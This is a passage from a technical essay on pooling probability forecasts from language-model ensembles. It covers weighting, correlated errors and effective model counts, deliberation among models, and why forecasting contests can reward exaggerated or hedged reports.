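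Douven also reduced the neural network to a formula with two models, in which the log odds are Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's. It scored 0.243 on the same 94 questions, which he takes as a sign that a few complementary models supply most of the benefit. But because two probabilities differ by at most 1, the formula's forecasts always fall between 0.27 and 0.73. That narrow range alone would explain most of its advantage over the plain mean.

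The study also shows that a language model's past record can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff and on 44% of those that resolved after it. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of 15 on the original question set and ninth on the 94 later questions. Weights based on the earlier scores would have rewarded models for having seen the answers. Douven's training questions have this problem, so weights fitted on questions without it might do better than his. A record should count only if the questions resolved after the model's cutoff, and preferably only if the model forecast them live.

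### Choosing one model instead

If one member is much better than the rest, the best weights may be close to 1 for that member and 0 for the others. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, seem to have found such a case. They took 30 live technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, asked language models which project in each pair would raise more money, and ranked the projects by number of wins. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the money the projects eventually raised.

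Combining the top three models with equal weights lowered this to about 0.69, and every larger ensemble also scored below the best model. Adding the best human expert to Gemini gave 0.67. Pairing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but the difference from Gemini alone was not statistically significant.

The top three were Gemini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. The rankings from GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini had a correlation of at least 0.80, so an equal average of these three was closer to one vote for Gemini and two for GPT-5. This is the double counting that regression weights are supposed to fix, and Csaszar and colleagues tested only equal weights. (Picking ensemble members for their diversity is another answer to the same problem.)

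Following the advice to use the best model also requires knowing which model is best. With 30 projects, the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish Gemini's performance from GPT-5's, and they identified the winner only after the money had come in. The models' order on a second set of 26 projects had a correlation of 0.54 with their order on the first, so a good record was informative but far from decisive. The study also used rankings, which leave out confidence. An ensemble of probability forecasts can become better calibrated without ranking events any better.

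Csaszar and colleagues found a possible substitute for a track record when a model is new. Among 19 models, higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, were associated with more accurate rankings. Scores on tests of general knowledge and programming were not. Humanity's Last Exam scores explained about a third of the variation between models, which is enough to justify giving a strong new model modestly more weight at first, much as intelligence tests helped Himmelstein and colleagues with new human forecasters.

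### What a weight can repair

Weighting works well against random error, and against duplication if the scheme accounts for duplication. It works poorly when a member misstates its confidence, because a weight changes how much the member's forecast counts without correcting the forecast itself.

Suppose three members all believe 0.75, but one exaggerates with b = 2 and reports 0.90. Averaging their log-odds with equal weights gives a probability of 0.81. Halving the exaggerator's weight lowers the pooled forecast only to 0.79. Restoring 0.75 requires a weight of zero, which would discard whatever the exaggerator knows on questions where the members know different things. If all three exaggerate this way, they all report 0.90, so any weighted average is also 0.90.

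The exception is a log-odds pool whose weights don't have to sum to 1. In such a pool, multiplying a member's log odds by 1/2 exactly cancels b = 2 if the other members' coefficients don't change, which amounts to recalibrating the member. This doesn't work in linear pooling, where halving a report of 0.90 adds 0.45 to the sum, but halving a report of 0.10 adds 0.05, which is further from 50% than the original report.

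Misstated confidence also distorts the past scores used to set the weights. A calibrated member that always reports 0.70 or 0.30 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed member that believes 0.75 or 0.25 would score 0.1875 if it reported those beliefs. With b = 2, it instead reports 0.90 or 0.10, which adds a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225 and raises its expected score to 0.21. Weights based on past scores would then be equal, and if the better-informed member exaggerated any more, it would get the smaller weight. Correcting each member's slope before calculating its weight avoids this, as long as the record is long enough to estimate both the slope and the weight.

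## Correlated errors and the value of another model

A model's past score measures its accuracy, but not how much it would add to a pool. A second model that makes the same mistakes as the first adds almost nothing, however accurate it is. People often judge what a new model adds by one of two measures that are simple to calculate but easy to misread: how much its forecasts differ from the others', or how strongly its errors correlate with theirs.

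### Disagreement and the error of an average

The squared error of an arithmetic mean equals the members' mean squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. If m is the mean of k forecasts pᵢ, and y is the outcome, then

(m − y)² = (1/k) Σ(pᵢ − y)² − (1/k) Σ(pᵢ − m)².

This follows from writing each pᵢ − y as (pᵢ − m) + (m − y) and squaring it. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

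Suppose two members forecast 0.60 and 0.90, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. Both forecasts are 0.15 from their average of 0.75, so the spread is 0.15² = 0.0225. The average's squared error is therefore 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625, which equals (1 − 0.75)².

Since the spread is never negative, the average's error is never larger than the members' mean error. But more disagreement doesn't always make the average better, because changing a forecast changes both the spread and the mean error. If the first member forecasts 0.40 instead of 0.60, the spread nearly triples, to 0.0625, but the mean error also rises, to 0.185, and the average's error almost doubles, to 0.1225. If the second member instead moves from 0.90 to 1.00, the spread rises to 0.04 and the average's error falls to 0.04. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*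 (2023) makes the same objection to the social scientist Scott Page, who popularized the identity as the "diversity prediction theorem". We can learn little about the effect of diversity from the identity unless we hold ability fixed.

In economists' forecasts of US output, by contrast, greater spread went with larger errors in the crowd's average. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found this in about 600 rounds of forecasts from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey, with an average of 37 forecasters each. Difficulty probably explains much of it, since hard questions produce both disagreement and error. Forecasts for a year ahead were about four times as spread out as those for the current quarter, and about a third as accurate. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) found no significant relationship between spread and the crowd's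 error.

Douven therefore defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, not as spread. But measures based on errors can also mislead, because they partly measure accuracy. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gave 30 language models multiple-choice questions and examined all 4,060 possible groups of three. One measure of diversity was the share of questions that two models did not both get right. Its rank correlation with the models' average error rate was 0.99, so using it to pick a diverse group would mostly select weak models.

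In every one of Kim's groups, the other members knew some answers that the best member didn't. Yet a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups, or 19% when Kim identified the best member on a separate half of the questions. Among groups of similar accuracy, those whose members failed together more often gained less from voting. That is the expected direction, but the effect was modest. (Votes also ignore confidence, so pooled probabilities might make better use of what the other members know.)

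### Three models with similar errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlation between the errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model read the title and background of 568 resolved Metaculus questions and replied with a single number. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, for a mean of 0.77. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the mean correlation was still 0.78 without the 27% of questions on which all three were nearly certain and right.

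Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". One way to express this is an effective number of members. If k members have equally large errors that average to zero, and any two have an error correlation of r, the expected squared error of their mean is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of one member. The mean is then as good as the mean of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) members with uncorrelated errors. Leslie Kish used this formula for survey samples in 1965, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). For Spiro's models it gives

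3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18,

or about 1.2. Spiro's figure is 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models (1/0.77).

Although the effective number of models is only 1.2, averaging them would still have improved accuracy. The three models' Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Combined with their biases and correlations, these imply that a plain average would have scored about 0.150, which is 0.025 better than the models' mean score and 0.011 better than Claude, the best of the three. The Metaculus community scored 0.084, though, and no average of these three models would have come close to that.

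Part of the remaining error came from a bias that all three models shared. Their forecasts were too high by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and by 25 points on technology questions. The overall bias accounts for about 0.012 of the averaged forecast's score. Adding a fourth model with the same bias wouldn't reduce this bias, but an intercept in Platt scaling could remove most of it.

Correlations from other tasks look much lower, but their baseline can differ. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.285 for seven models answering factual questions, which gives an effective number of 2.58 models. An error in that study is a wrong answer, so independent models would have a correlation of zero if the questions were equally hard, whereas the errors of independent probability forecasters would still be correlated.

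### Why independent forecasters have correlated errors

All forecast errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. If the event happens, every forecast below 1 is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0 is too high. Two members that always forecast 0.50 have an error correlation of 1 at any base rate, even though neither has copied the other.

For calibrated members, a short derivation shows how large this effect is. Suppose two members have the same Brier score B and their signals are independent given the outcome. Let q be the base rate and v = q(1 − q) the variance of the outcome. Since a calibrated forecast has Cov(p, y) = Var(p),

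B = Var(p) − 2Cov(p, y) + v = v − Var(p),

so Var(p) and Cov(p, y) both equal v − B. A member's average forecast is therefore higher by (v − B)/v when the event happens than when it doesn't. With independent signals, this is the only reason the two forecasts move together, so

Cov(p₁, p₂) = v × ((v − B)/v)² = (v − B)²/v.

The covariance of the two errors is then

Cov(p₁ − y, p₂ − y) = (v − B)²/v − 2(v − B) + v = B²/v.

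Each error has variance B, and dividing by it gives the correlation:

**r = B / (q(1 − q)).**

Spiro's models had an average Brier score of 0.175. If half the events happened (q = 0.5), two calibrated members with that score and independent evidence would have an error correlation of 0.70. If 36% happened, as in Sevilla's sample of Metaculus questions, the correlation would be 0.76, almost exactly the 0.77 that Spiro found. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but forecasters with these Brier scores would have correlations far above that range even if their evidence were independent.

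Using an error correlation as ρ in the formula for d can therefore be a serious mistake. Take three calibrated members who each say either 0.77 or 0.23, with a base rate of 50% and independent signals. Each has a Brier score of 0.175, and their error correlation is 0.70. When all three say 0.77, the right pooled forecast is 0.98, because ρ is 0 and d is 3. Setting ρ to 0.70 would give d = 1.25 and a forecast of 0.82.

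The effective number of 1.2 thus measures only how little a plain average reduces squared error. A better pooling rule might recover more of the members' combined information.

It would be convenient to subtract the part of the correlation that comes from the shared outcome. For calibrated members with equal Brier scores, this is possible. If c is the correlation between their forecasts within each outcome, then

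r = B/v + (1 − B/v) × c.

With r = 0.77, c would be 0.23 if q were 0.5, but only about 0.04 if q were 0.36. Neither number is an estimate for Spiro's models, because those models weren't calibrated. They leaned towards Yes and were overconfident in the middle of the range, where events they put at about 50% usually happened less often than that.

Miscalibration matters because it changes the error correlation even when the members' information stays the same. This table shows what happens when the members from the last example distort their reports:

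| Reporting slope | Reports | Brier score | Error correlation | Correlation within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 (hedging) | 0.65 or 0.35 | 0.191 | 0.92 | 0 |
| b = 1 (honest) | 0.77 or 0.23 | 0.175 | 0.70 | 0 |
| b = 2 (exaggerating) | 0.92 or 0.08 | 0.197 | 0.37 | 0 |

Members look nearly identical when they hedge and diverse when they exaggerate, so choosing members for low error correlations would tend to favor exaggerators. Spiro's figure of 0.77 mixes accuracy, miscalibration and shared information, so it can't be used as ρ.

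### Estimating ρ

As the last column of the table suggests, it is better to compare members' signals separately within each outcome. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, does this for forecasts whose log odds are roughly Gaussian within each outcome. *Tell Me Why* (2025) uses the same definition of ρ and arrives at the earlier formula for d.

To apply the method, an analyst converts every forecast to log odds and separates the questions that resolved Yes from those that resolved No. Within each group, the analyst subtracts each member's average from that member's forecasts, then recombines the groups and calculates the correlation between the members' remaining deviations. If two members' forecasts tend to be unusually high on the same Yes questions, and on the same No questions, their noise is correlated.

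Hedging or exaggerating by a constant slope b doesn't affect the result, because multiplying a member's log odds by b leaves its correlations unchanged. A constant lean towards Yes doesn't affect it either. Caps do, because they turn many different forecasts into the same number.

Differences between questions are the main difficulty in estimating the correlation. If one question has a base rate of 2% and another 60%, every member will give a lower forecast on the first, and the members will seem to share noise when they only share a sensible starting point. Subtracting each question's base rate in log odds removes this effect. Differences in difficulty are harder to remove, and they also raise the estimate because all members are more confident on easy questions. Comparing questions of the same kind with similar time left helps, but the estimate will probably still be somewhat high. This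 makes d too small, which is the safer error for a pool that might be overconfident.

The method also needs a fairly long record. With 50 resolved questions, an estimated correlation of 0.5 between two members has a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.68. For ten members, the ends of that interval imply factors of 3.0 and 1.4. Averaging over all 45 pairs narrows the range, but less than averaging 45 independent estimates would, because every pair answered the same questions.

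It's still worth trying to account for correlation, because assuming independence can make the combined forecast much worse. In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, adding up their log odds worked as well as the full model when ρ was 0, but the score of this method fell steeply as ρ and the number of experts rose. At ρ = 0.5, even a plain average of probabilities did about as well as the full model.

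### The hardest member to replace

A more direct way to value a model is to remove it and see how much worse the best remaining team performs. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five models this way on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus' tournament for the second quarter of 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained on forecasting questions. Each model was given the same kind of research.

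Each team consisted of five forecasts, with at most three from the same model, so there were 101 possible teams. The researchers averaged each team's forecasts, limited the result to between 5% and 95%, and calculated a log score on which always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

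Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best ensemble without it scored about 1.7 points lower. Removing the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points, while removing only Gemini 3 Pro or only GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Combining only those two improved the score by at most 0.6 points over the better one alone.

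Aitchison and colleagues attribute Grok 4's value to its low correlation with the other models. However, they measured how far its forecasts differed from the others', which is closer to spread than to error correlation. This matters less than usual here because the five models' individual scores were within a few points of each other. When models are about equally accurate, one that disagrees more with the others probably makes different mistakes.

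The gains are small and uncertain. A gain of 1.7 points means giving the actual outcome about 1.2% more probability, such as 0.81 instead of 0.80. The paper has no confidence intervals, and the researchers picked the best teams using the same 113 questions on which they scored them. One question could account for the entire difference. If four forecasts gave the actual outcome 5% and Grok 4 gave it 95%, the team's average would be 23% instead of 5%, adding 220 points on that question and 1.9 points to the average over all 113. The researchers consider the ranking of the models robust and the exact amounts only indicative, but with so few questions the ranking could also change.

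### How much more models can add

Even a careful choice of members runs into a limit if all models find the same questions hard. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate this limit for true-or-false questions with a *Gaussian copula*, a way to link events that have different probabilities through correlated bell curves. Each model j has a hidden score on each question:

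Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ.

U is the same for all models and represents how easy the question is, while ξⱼ is specific to one model. Both are standard Gaussian variables. A model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold, which depends on its overall error rate ε. If U is low enough, most of the models are wrong together and combining their answers can't help. With an unlimited number of equally accurate models, the best possible combination still has an error rate of

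Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, this limit is 3% for ρ = 0.2, 13% for ρ = 0.55 and 19% for ρ = 0.9.

Like the ρ in the formula for d, ρ here is a correlation given the right answer. The symmetric model behind that formula has the same limit if a forecast counts as right when it is on the correct side of 50%.

On medical exam questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 models. ρ was 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. If forecasts had similar correlations, two equally good models from the same family would be worth about 1.14 independent ones, and two from different families about 1.38. Correlations could be quite different on questions about the future, particularly if all the members read the same news.

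The researchers used this to choose models. They prove that if errors are independent, the best group is the most accurate models. When errors are not independent, they add one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers add the most information about the right answer. With five models, this gave an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. The best model alone was wrong about 16.9% of the time in one run, so adding the next four by accuracy did not reduce the error rate.

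Their method kept to fairly accurate models from several families. A simpler method that penalized similar answers chose a model with only 66% accuracy as its second pick, and the method's error rate never fell much below 17.3%. Beyond about seven models, the advantage of careful selection shrank, partly because the number of possible answer patterns doubles with each added model and most patterns become too rare to learn from. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that larger pools don't consistently forecast better.

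### Letting members read each other's reasoning

Members can also exchange arguments before anyone pools their forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 resolved questions from the same Metaculus tournament. Three members first forecast separately, then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and forecast again. Mixed groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other groups had three copies of one of these models. Members received either the same background information or different parts of it. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast (lower is better).

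| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Different parts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies | Different parts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation helped mixed groups by about 4% and had no measurable effect on copies. Only one of the four results is significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for four tests. The difference between mixed groups and copies is slightly stronger evidence. With the same information, their changes differ by 0.040, or about 2.5 standard errors if the two are independent.

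The natural explanation is that a copy's reasoning contains the same mistakes, so reading it only makes a member more confident in them. But as Xu and colleagues point out, the study didn't directly measure whether different models had different error patterns. It also couldn't test the exchange of facts, because the background information didn't improve the members' forecasts.

Mixed groups were also ahead before any discussion, by 0.024 when members had the same information and by 0.042 when they had different parts of it. A developer with three copies of one model would therefore probably gain at least as much from replacing two of them with other models as from adding a round of discussion to a mixed group. After a discussion, the pooled forecast should need less extremizing, as it does with human teams, so a value of d estimated from the members' separate forecasts will be too large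 for the revised ones.

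## When a forecaster gains by misreporting

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. In most contests, the score only decides the ranking, and the forecaster wants to come first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, the first of whom believes an event has a probability of 0.80 and the second 0.90. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster reports 0.95 instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance, though their expected Brier score gets worse by 0.15² = 0.0225.

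Rewards other than prizes can also encourage misreporting. *Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) explains that a reward generally fails to encourage honesty unless it is proportional to a proper score. A weather forecaster who gets a bonus for passing some threshold has a reason to gamble when just short of it. A company that tests several models and deploys only the one with the best score gives the models' developers the same incentive, since the developer of the second-best model earns nothing.

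Witkowski and colleagues also prove that if a contest picks its winner without any randomness, honesty can't be strictly better than every alternative. The questions can resolve in only finitely many ways, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must win in exactly the same cases as the honest one. This result is fairly weak because it doesn't show that anyone gains by being dishonest, or how far their reports would stray from their beliefs. Both depend on what the forecaster wants and who the rivals are.

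### A bonus for beating a rival

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model a forecaster who cares about both accuracy and rank. With θ as the importance of rank, the forecaster maximizes the expected value of

(1 − θ) × score + θ × (1 for beating the rival, 0 otherwise).

They show that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one believed.

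A simple case shows by how much. Suppose the base rate is 50%, the two forecasters have independent evidence given the outcome, and the rival is honest, calibrated and equally likely to hold any belief between 0 and 1. The rival's forecasts then tend to be higher when the event happens. If it happens, a report of r beats the rival with probability r², and if it doesn't, with probability (1 − r)². With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p therefore maximizes

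−(1 − θ)(r − p)² + θ[pr² + (1 − p)(1 − r)²].

Setting the derivative to zero gives, for θ below ½,

**r − ½ = (p − ½)/(1 − 2θ),**

with reports cut off at 0 and 1. At θ = 0.2, the forecaster multiplies the belief's distance from 50% by 1.67. A belief of 0.65 becomes a report of 0.75, and anyone who believes 0.80 or more reports 1. If θ is ½ or more, every report is 0 or 1 (except from someone who believes exactly 0.50). Even a small θ produces some exaggeration, because the first step away from honesty costs almost nothing in expected score, while the chance of winning starts to rise at once.

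If the rival also competes, both exaggerate. In this example, the equilibrium multiplier a for moderately confident forecasters satisfies

a(a − 1) = 2θ/(1 − θ),

which gives 1.37 at θ = 0.2. It is smaller than 1.67 because an exaggerating rival's reports are further apart, so each further step overtakes fewer of them. A belief of 0.65 now becomes 0.70, a reporting slope b of about 1.4. Above a belief of about 0.78, both forecasters jump straight to 1, so even this simple contest produces a distortion that no single slope describes.

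Both forecasters in the example have calibrated beliefs, but they would look overconfident to anyone who took their reports at face value. Lichtendahl and Winkler make this point and add that a decision maker who allows for the exaggeration can still be calibrated.

Exaggeration can even improve a plain average. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) modeled forecasters who have both shared and private information, and found that the average forecast was more accurate when they competed than when they reported honestly. Competition makes forecasters give more weight to their private information, which has some of the same effect on the average as extremizing. Extremizing that average as well could make it overconfident. But this is a poor reason to run a contest because, as Witkowski and colleagues point out, methods such as extremizing can make good use of honest reports.

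### One question and one prize

When only the prize matters (θ = 1), information and exaggeration interact in a less obvious way. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, start with a single question and two forecasters. One knows the event's true probability p. The other knows nothing and believes 0.50. Take p = 0.3:

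| Informed forecaster's report | Uninformed forecaster's report | Informed forecaster's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (honest) | 0.50 (honest) | 0.70 |
| 0.30 (honest) | 0 or 1 at random | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 at random | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 (honest) | 0.70 |

If both are honest, the informed forecaster wins whenever the event doesn't happen. The uninformed forecaster can do better by guessing 0 or 1, which makes the contest even. The informed forecaster then does best to report 0. Half the time the rival also reports 0 and they tie, and half the time the rival reports 1 and loses with probability 1 − p. For any p below ½, the informed forecaster's chance of winning is

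½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − p) = ¾ − p/2,

and the rival's is ¼ + p/2. At p = 0.3 these are 0.60 and 0.40. Neither can gain by changing strategy: the uninformed forecaster would fall back to 0.30 by returning to an honest 0.50.

Exaggeration helps the weaker forecaster here, raising their chance from 0.30 to 0.40. The stronger one exaggerates only to limit the damage. Averaging the two reports would give 0 or 0.50, depending on the guess, even though one forecaster knew the answer was 0.30.

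### Protecting a lead

Monroe and colleagues show that such behavior doesn't generally fade in longer contests, even though luck evens out over many questions, and that the direction can even reverse. With just two questions and p between ⅓ and ½, the informed forecaster already mixes the two distortions, sometimes reporting 0.50 on both questions and otherwise 0 on one and 0.50 on the other.

Their main example has many questions, each with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. One forecaster knows the probability for each question, and the rest know nothing and report about 0.50. With 32 questions or more, the informed forecaster has a better chance of winning by reporting 0.7 and 0.3, halfway towards the others' forecasts, than by reporting truthfully.

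The arithmetic is simple if the rivals report exactly 0.50. Reword the questions so that each event has a probability of 0.9, and let s be the share that happen. A forecaster who always reports r has an average Brier score of r² − 2rs + s, and the rivals score 0.25. The informed forecaster therefore wins if

s > (r + ½)/2.

An honest report of 0.9 wins if more than 70% of the events happen, while a hedged report of 0.7 wins if more than 60% do. The hedged report therefore wins whenever the honest one does.

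Monroe and colleagues explain both distortions by the variance of scores. If an event has true probability p and a forecaster reports r, the standard deviation of the Brier score on that question is |2r − 1| × √(p(1 − p)), so the score varies less when the report is closer to 50%.

| Report when p = 0.9 | Average lead over a rival at 0.50 | Standard deviation | Lead divided by standard deviation |
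|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Hedging reduces the expected lead by a quarter but halves the influence of luck. A forecaster who is behind wants more variance instead, and will accept a worse average score to get it, because they lose if everything goes as expected.

The incentive to hedge is often tiny. With 32 questions, the honest forecaster in this example already wins more than 99.9% of the time against a single rival. With ten questions, hedging raises the chance of winning from about 96% to 99%. Hedging also worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04 per question, so a forecaster who cared even slightly about accuracy would probably stay honest in the longer contest. The example disproves the general claim about long contests, but its winner is hardly in doubt.

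A real lead is usually narrower, and players can see it. In 2010 MacKay was leading a World Cup forecasting tournament at the University of York with a few games to go, and switched to more cautious probabilities. These turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' probabilities, which the player in second place had been submitting. If the leader and the runner-up give the same forecasts, the gap between them can't change.

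Depending on the gap, a runner-up's best reply can be to exaggerate their belief or to report the opposite of it. Suppose both players believe 0.70 on the last question, the leader reports it, and the runner-up is 0.05 behind in total Brier score. Reporting 1 gains 0.09 on the leader if the event happens, which is enough to win 70% of the time. If the gap is 0.20, reporting 1 can't close it. Only a low report can, and reporting 0 wins if the event doesn't happen, a 30% chance. Anyone pooling these forecasts would need to know the standings as well as the forecaster's usual slope.

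### When near-honesty returns

The chance of winning rises with a forecaster's score along an S-shaped curve. When a forecaster is far behind, the curve bends upwards, so a gain raises the chance of winning more than an equally large loss lowers it, and variance helps. When the forecaster is far ahead, the curve bends downwards and variance hurts. Near the middle the curve is almost straight, so maximizing the chance of winning is nearly the same as maximizing the expected score, which requires honest reporting.

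Monroe and colleagues prove a version of this for two forecasters. Each will be nearly honest on every question if both are uncertain enough about the outcomes and each other's reports, and both put their own chance of winning between about 20% and 80%. The largest possible distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

More questions also make it harder to meet the theorem's conditions. If one forecaster is slightly better, their expected lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, but the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number. Eventually the weaker forecaster has no real chance of winning, and both again have reasons to distort their forecasts. The theorem therefore best fits close contests of moderate length.

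It also covers only two forecasters. With a larger group of good forecasters, each has to beat the best score among the others, and whoever gets that score has usually been lucky. Monroe and colleagues therefore conjecture that skilled forecasters will exaggerate too. They also conjecture that, with enough questions, one of the best forecasters will still usually win. If both conjectures are right, a contest could be a good way to find skilled forecasters even though the probabilities they report are exaggerated.

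### Very large contests

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes contests among many forecasters who all have the same information. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a probability of 0.70, and the report closest to the outcome wins, with ties broken at random. In equilibrium, seven report 1 and three report 0. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, since 0.70/7 and 0.30/3 are both 0.10. A forecaster who switched from 1 to 0 would share that side with three others and win only 7.5% of the time. A forecaster who honestly reported 0.70 would never win, because someone else would always be closer.

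No report in this group is close to what its members believe, but the arithmetic mean is exactly 0.70. The median is 1, and the log-odds mean is undefined when the reports include both 0 and 1. Pushing the arithmetic mean away from 0.5 would make it worse. So a pooling rule that works well for honest forecasters can be wrong for a contest.

With several questions, each forecaster answers 0 or 1 on every question, and the number of forecasters who give a particular list of answers is roughly proportional to the probability that the list comes true. If the forecasters choose at random instead of settling into fixed positions, each picks a given list with roughly that list's true probability. Either way, the winner is the forecaster whose list happened to come true, and readers can learn almost nothing about the probabilities from the winning entry.

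Few real contests are large enough for this result. Frongillo and colleagues prove that all equilibria with fixed positions take this form once the number of forecasters exceeds 1/p₀, where p₀ is the probability of the least likely list of outcomes. With m questions, p₀ is at most 1/2^m, so ten questions require more than 1,024 forecasters and 20 require more than a million. The 274 bots in Metaculus' summer tournament would be enough for at most eight questions. For smaller groups, the equilibrium is unknown and reports might be less extreme. The result applies best to a large crowd competing over one or two events.

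### Betting on one hidden factor

Long contests can still reward a gamble if many of the questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone forecasting 2025 politics and economics in September 2024. An honest forecaster would make a forecast for each possible winner of the US presidential election and average the two. Someone who only wants to top the ranking should pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

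Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the flips that follow land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so the honest forecast for each flip is ½. These are the expected log scores per flip (higher is better):

| Forecast | Flips favor heads | Flips favor tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
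| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second in both cases. With 100 flips, the honest forecaster would win about 4% of the time, and the two gamblers would split the remaining wins. Adding more questions lowers the honest forecaster's chance of winning, because every question depends on the same hidden coin.

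Checking calibration won't expose the gamble. If the flips favor heads, the forecaster who always said 2/3 was perfectly calibrated, and the honest one seems to have leaned too far towards tails. A correction fitted to that contest would carry the winner's lucky guess into the next one. To guard against this, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecast dates far enough apart that the same unknown event doesn't affect all of them.

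If someone tests many models that lean different ways on the election, the top scorer will probably be one whose lean turned out to be right. Its score will overstate its skill, even if the gamble wasn't deliberate.

People do make such bets on purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports on a contest with 508 entrants and 71 questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. He judged an outcome by its probability divided by the number of competitors likely to make similar predictions. This is close to the reasoning in Frongillo and colleagues' equilibrium. Kupyn thought others underrated the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. Since last place was no worse than second, he gave higher forecasts on all these questions than he would have given on each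 alone. He thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, wrote in his entry that he was being overconfident on purpose, and that he would have been honest if the organizer had asked for that instead of promising the winner eternal glory. Andrew Landgraf won another contest, on US college basketball in 2017. He modeled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, according to an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote.

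These accounts show that strategic forecasting happens, but not how common it is, because forecasters whose gambles fail don't give winners' interviews. In the 2022 contest, the average of all 508 entries still did better than 84% of the entrants, so any strategic entries did not ruin the crowd's forecast.

### Reputation and the consensus

Professional forecasters usually compete for clients and jobs, not prizes. The handbook chapter *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* describes two opposing incentives they face. The most accurate forecaster gets far more public attention than the runner-up, which encourages forecasters to stand out. But those who stray from the consensus and turn out to be wrong get bad publicity, so forecasters also have a reason to stay close to it. *Competitive Dynamics in Forecasting* (Evgeniou, Fang and colleagues, 2013) describes the same trade-off for stock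 analysts, who can see their peers' earnings forecasts before publishing their own.

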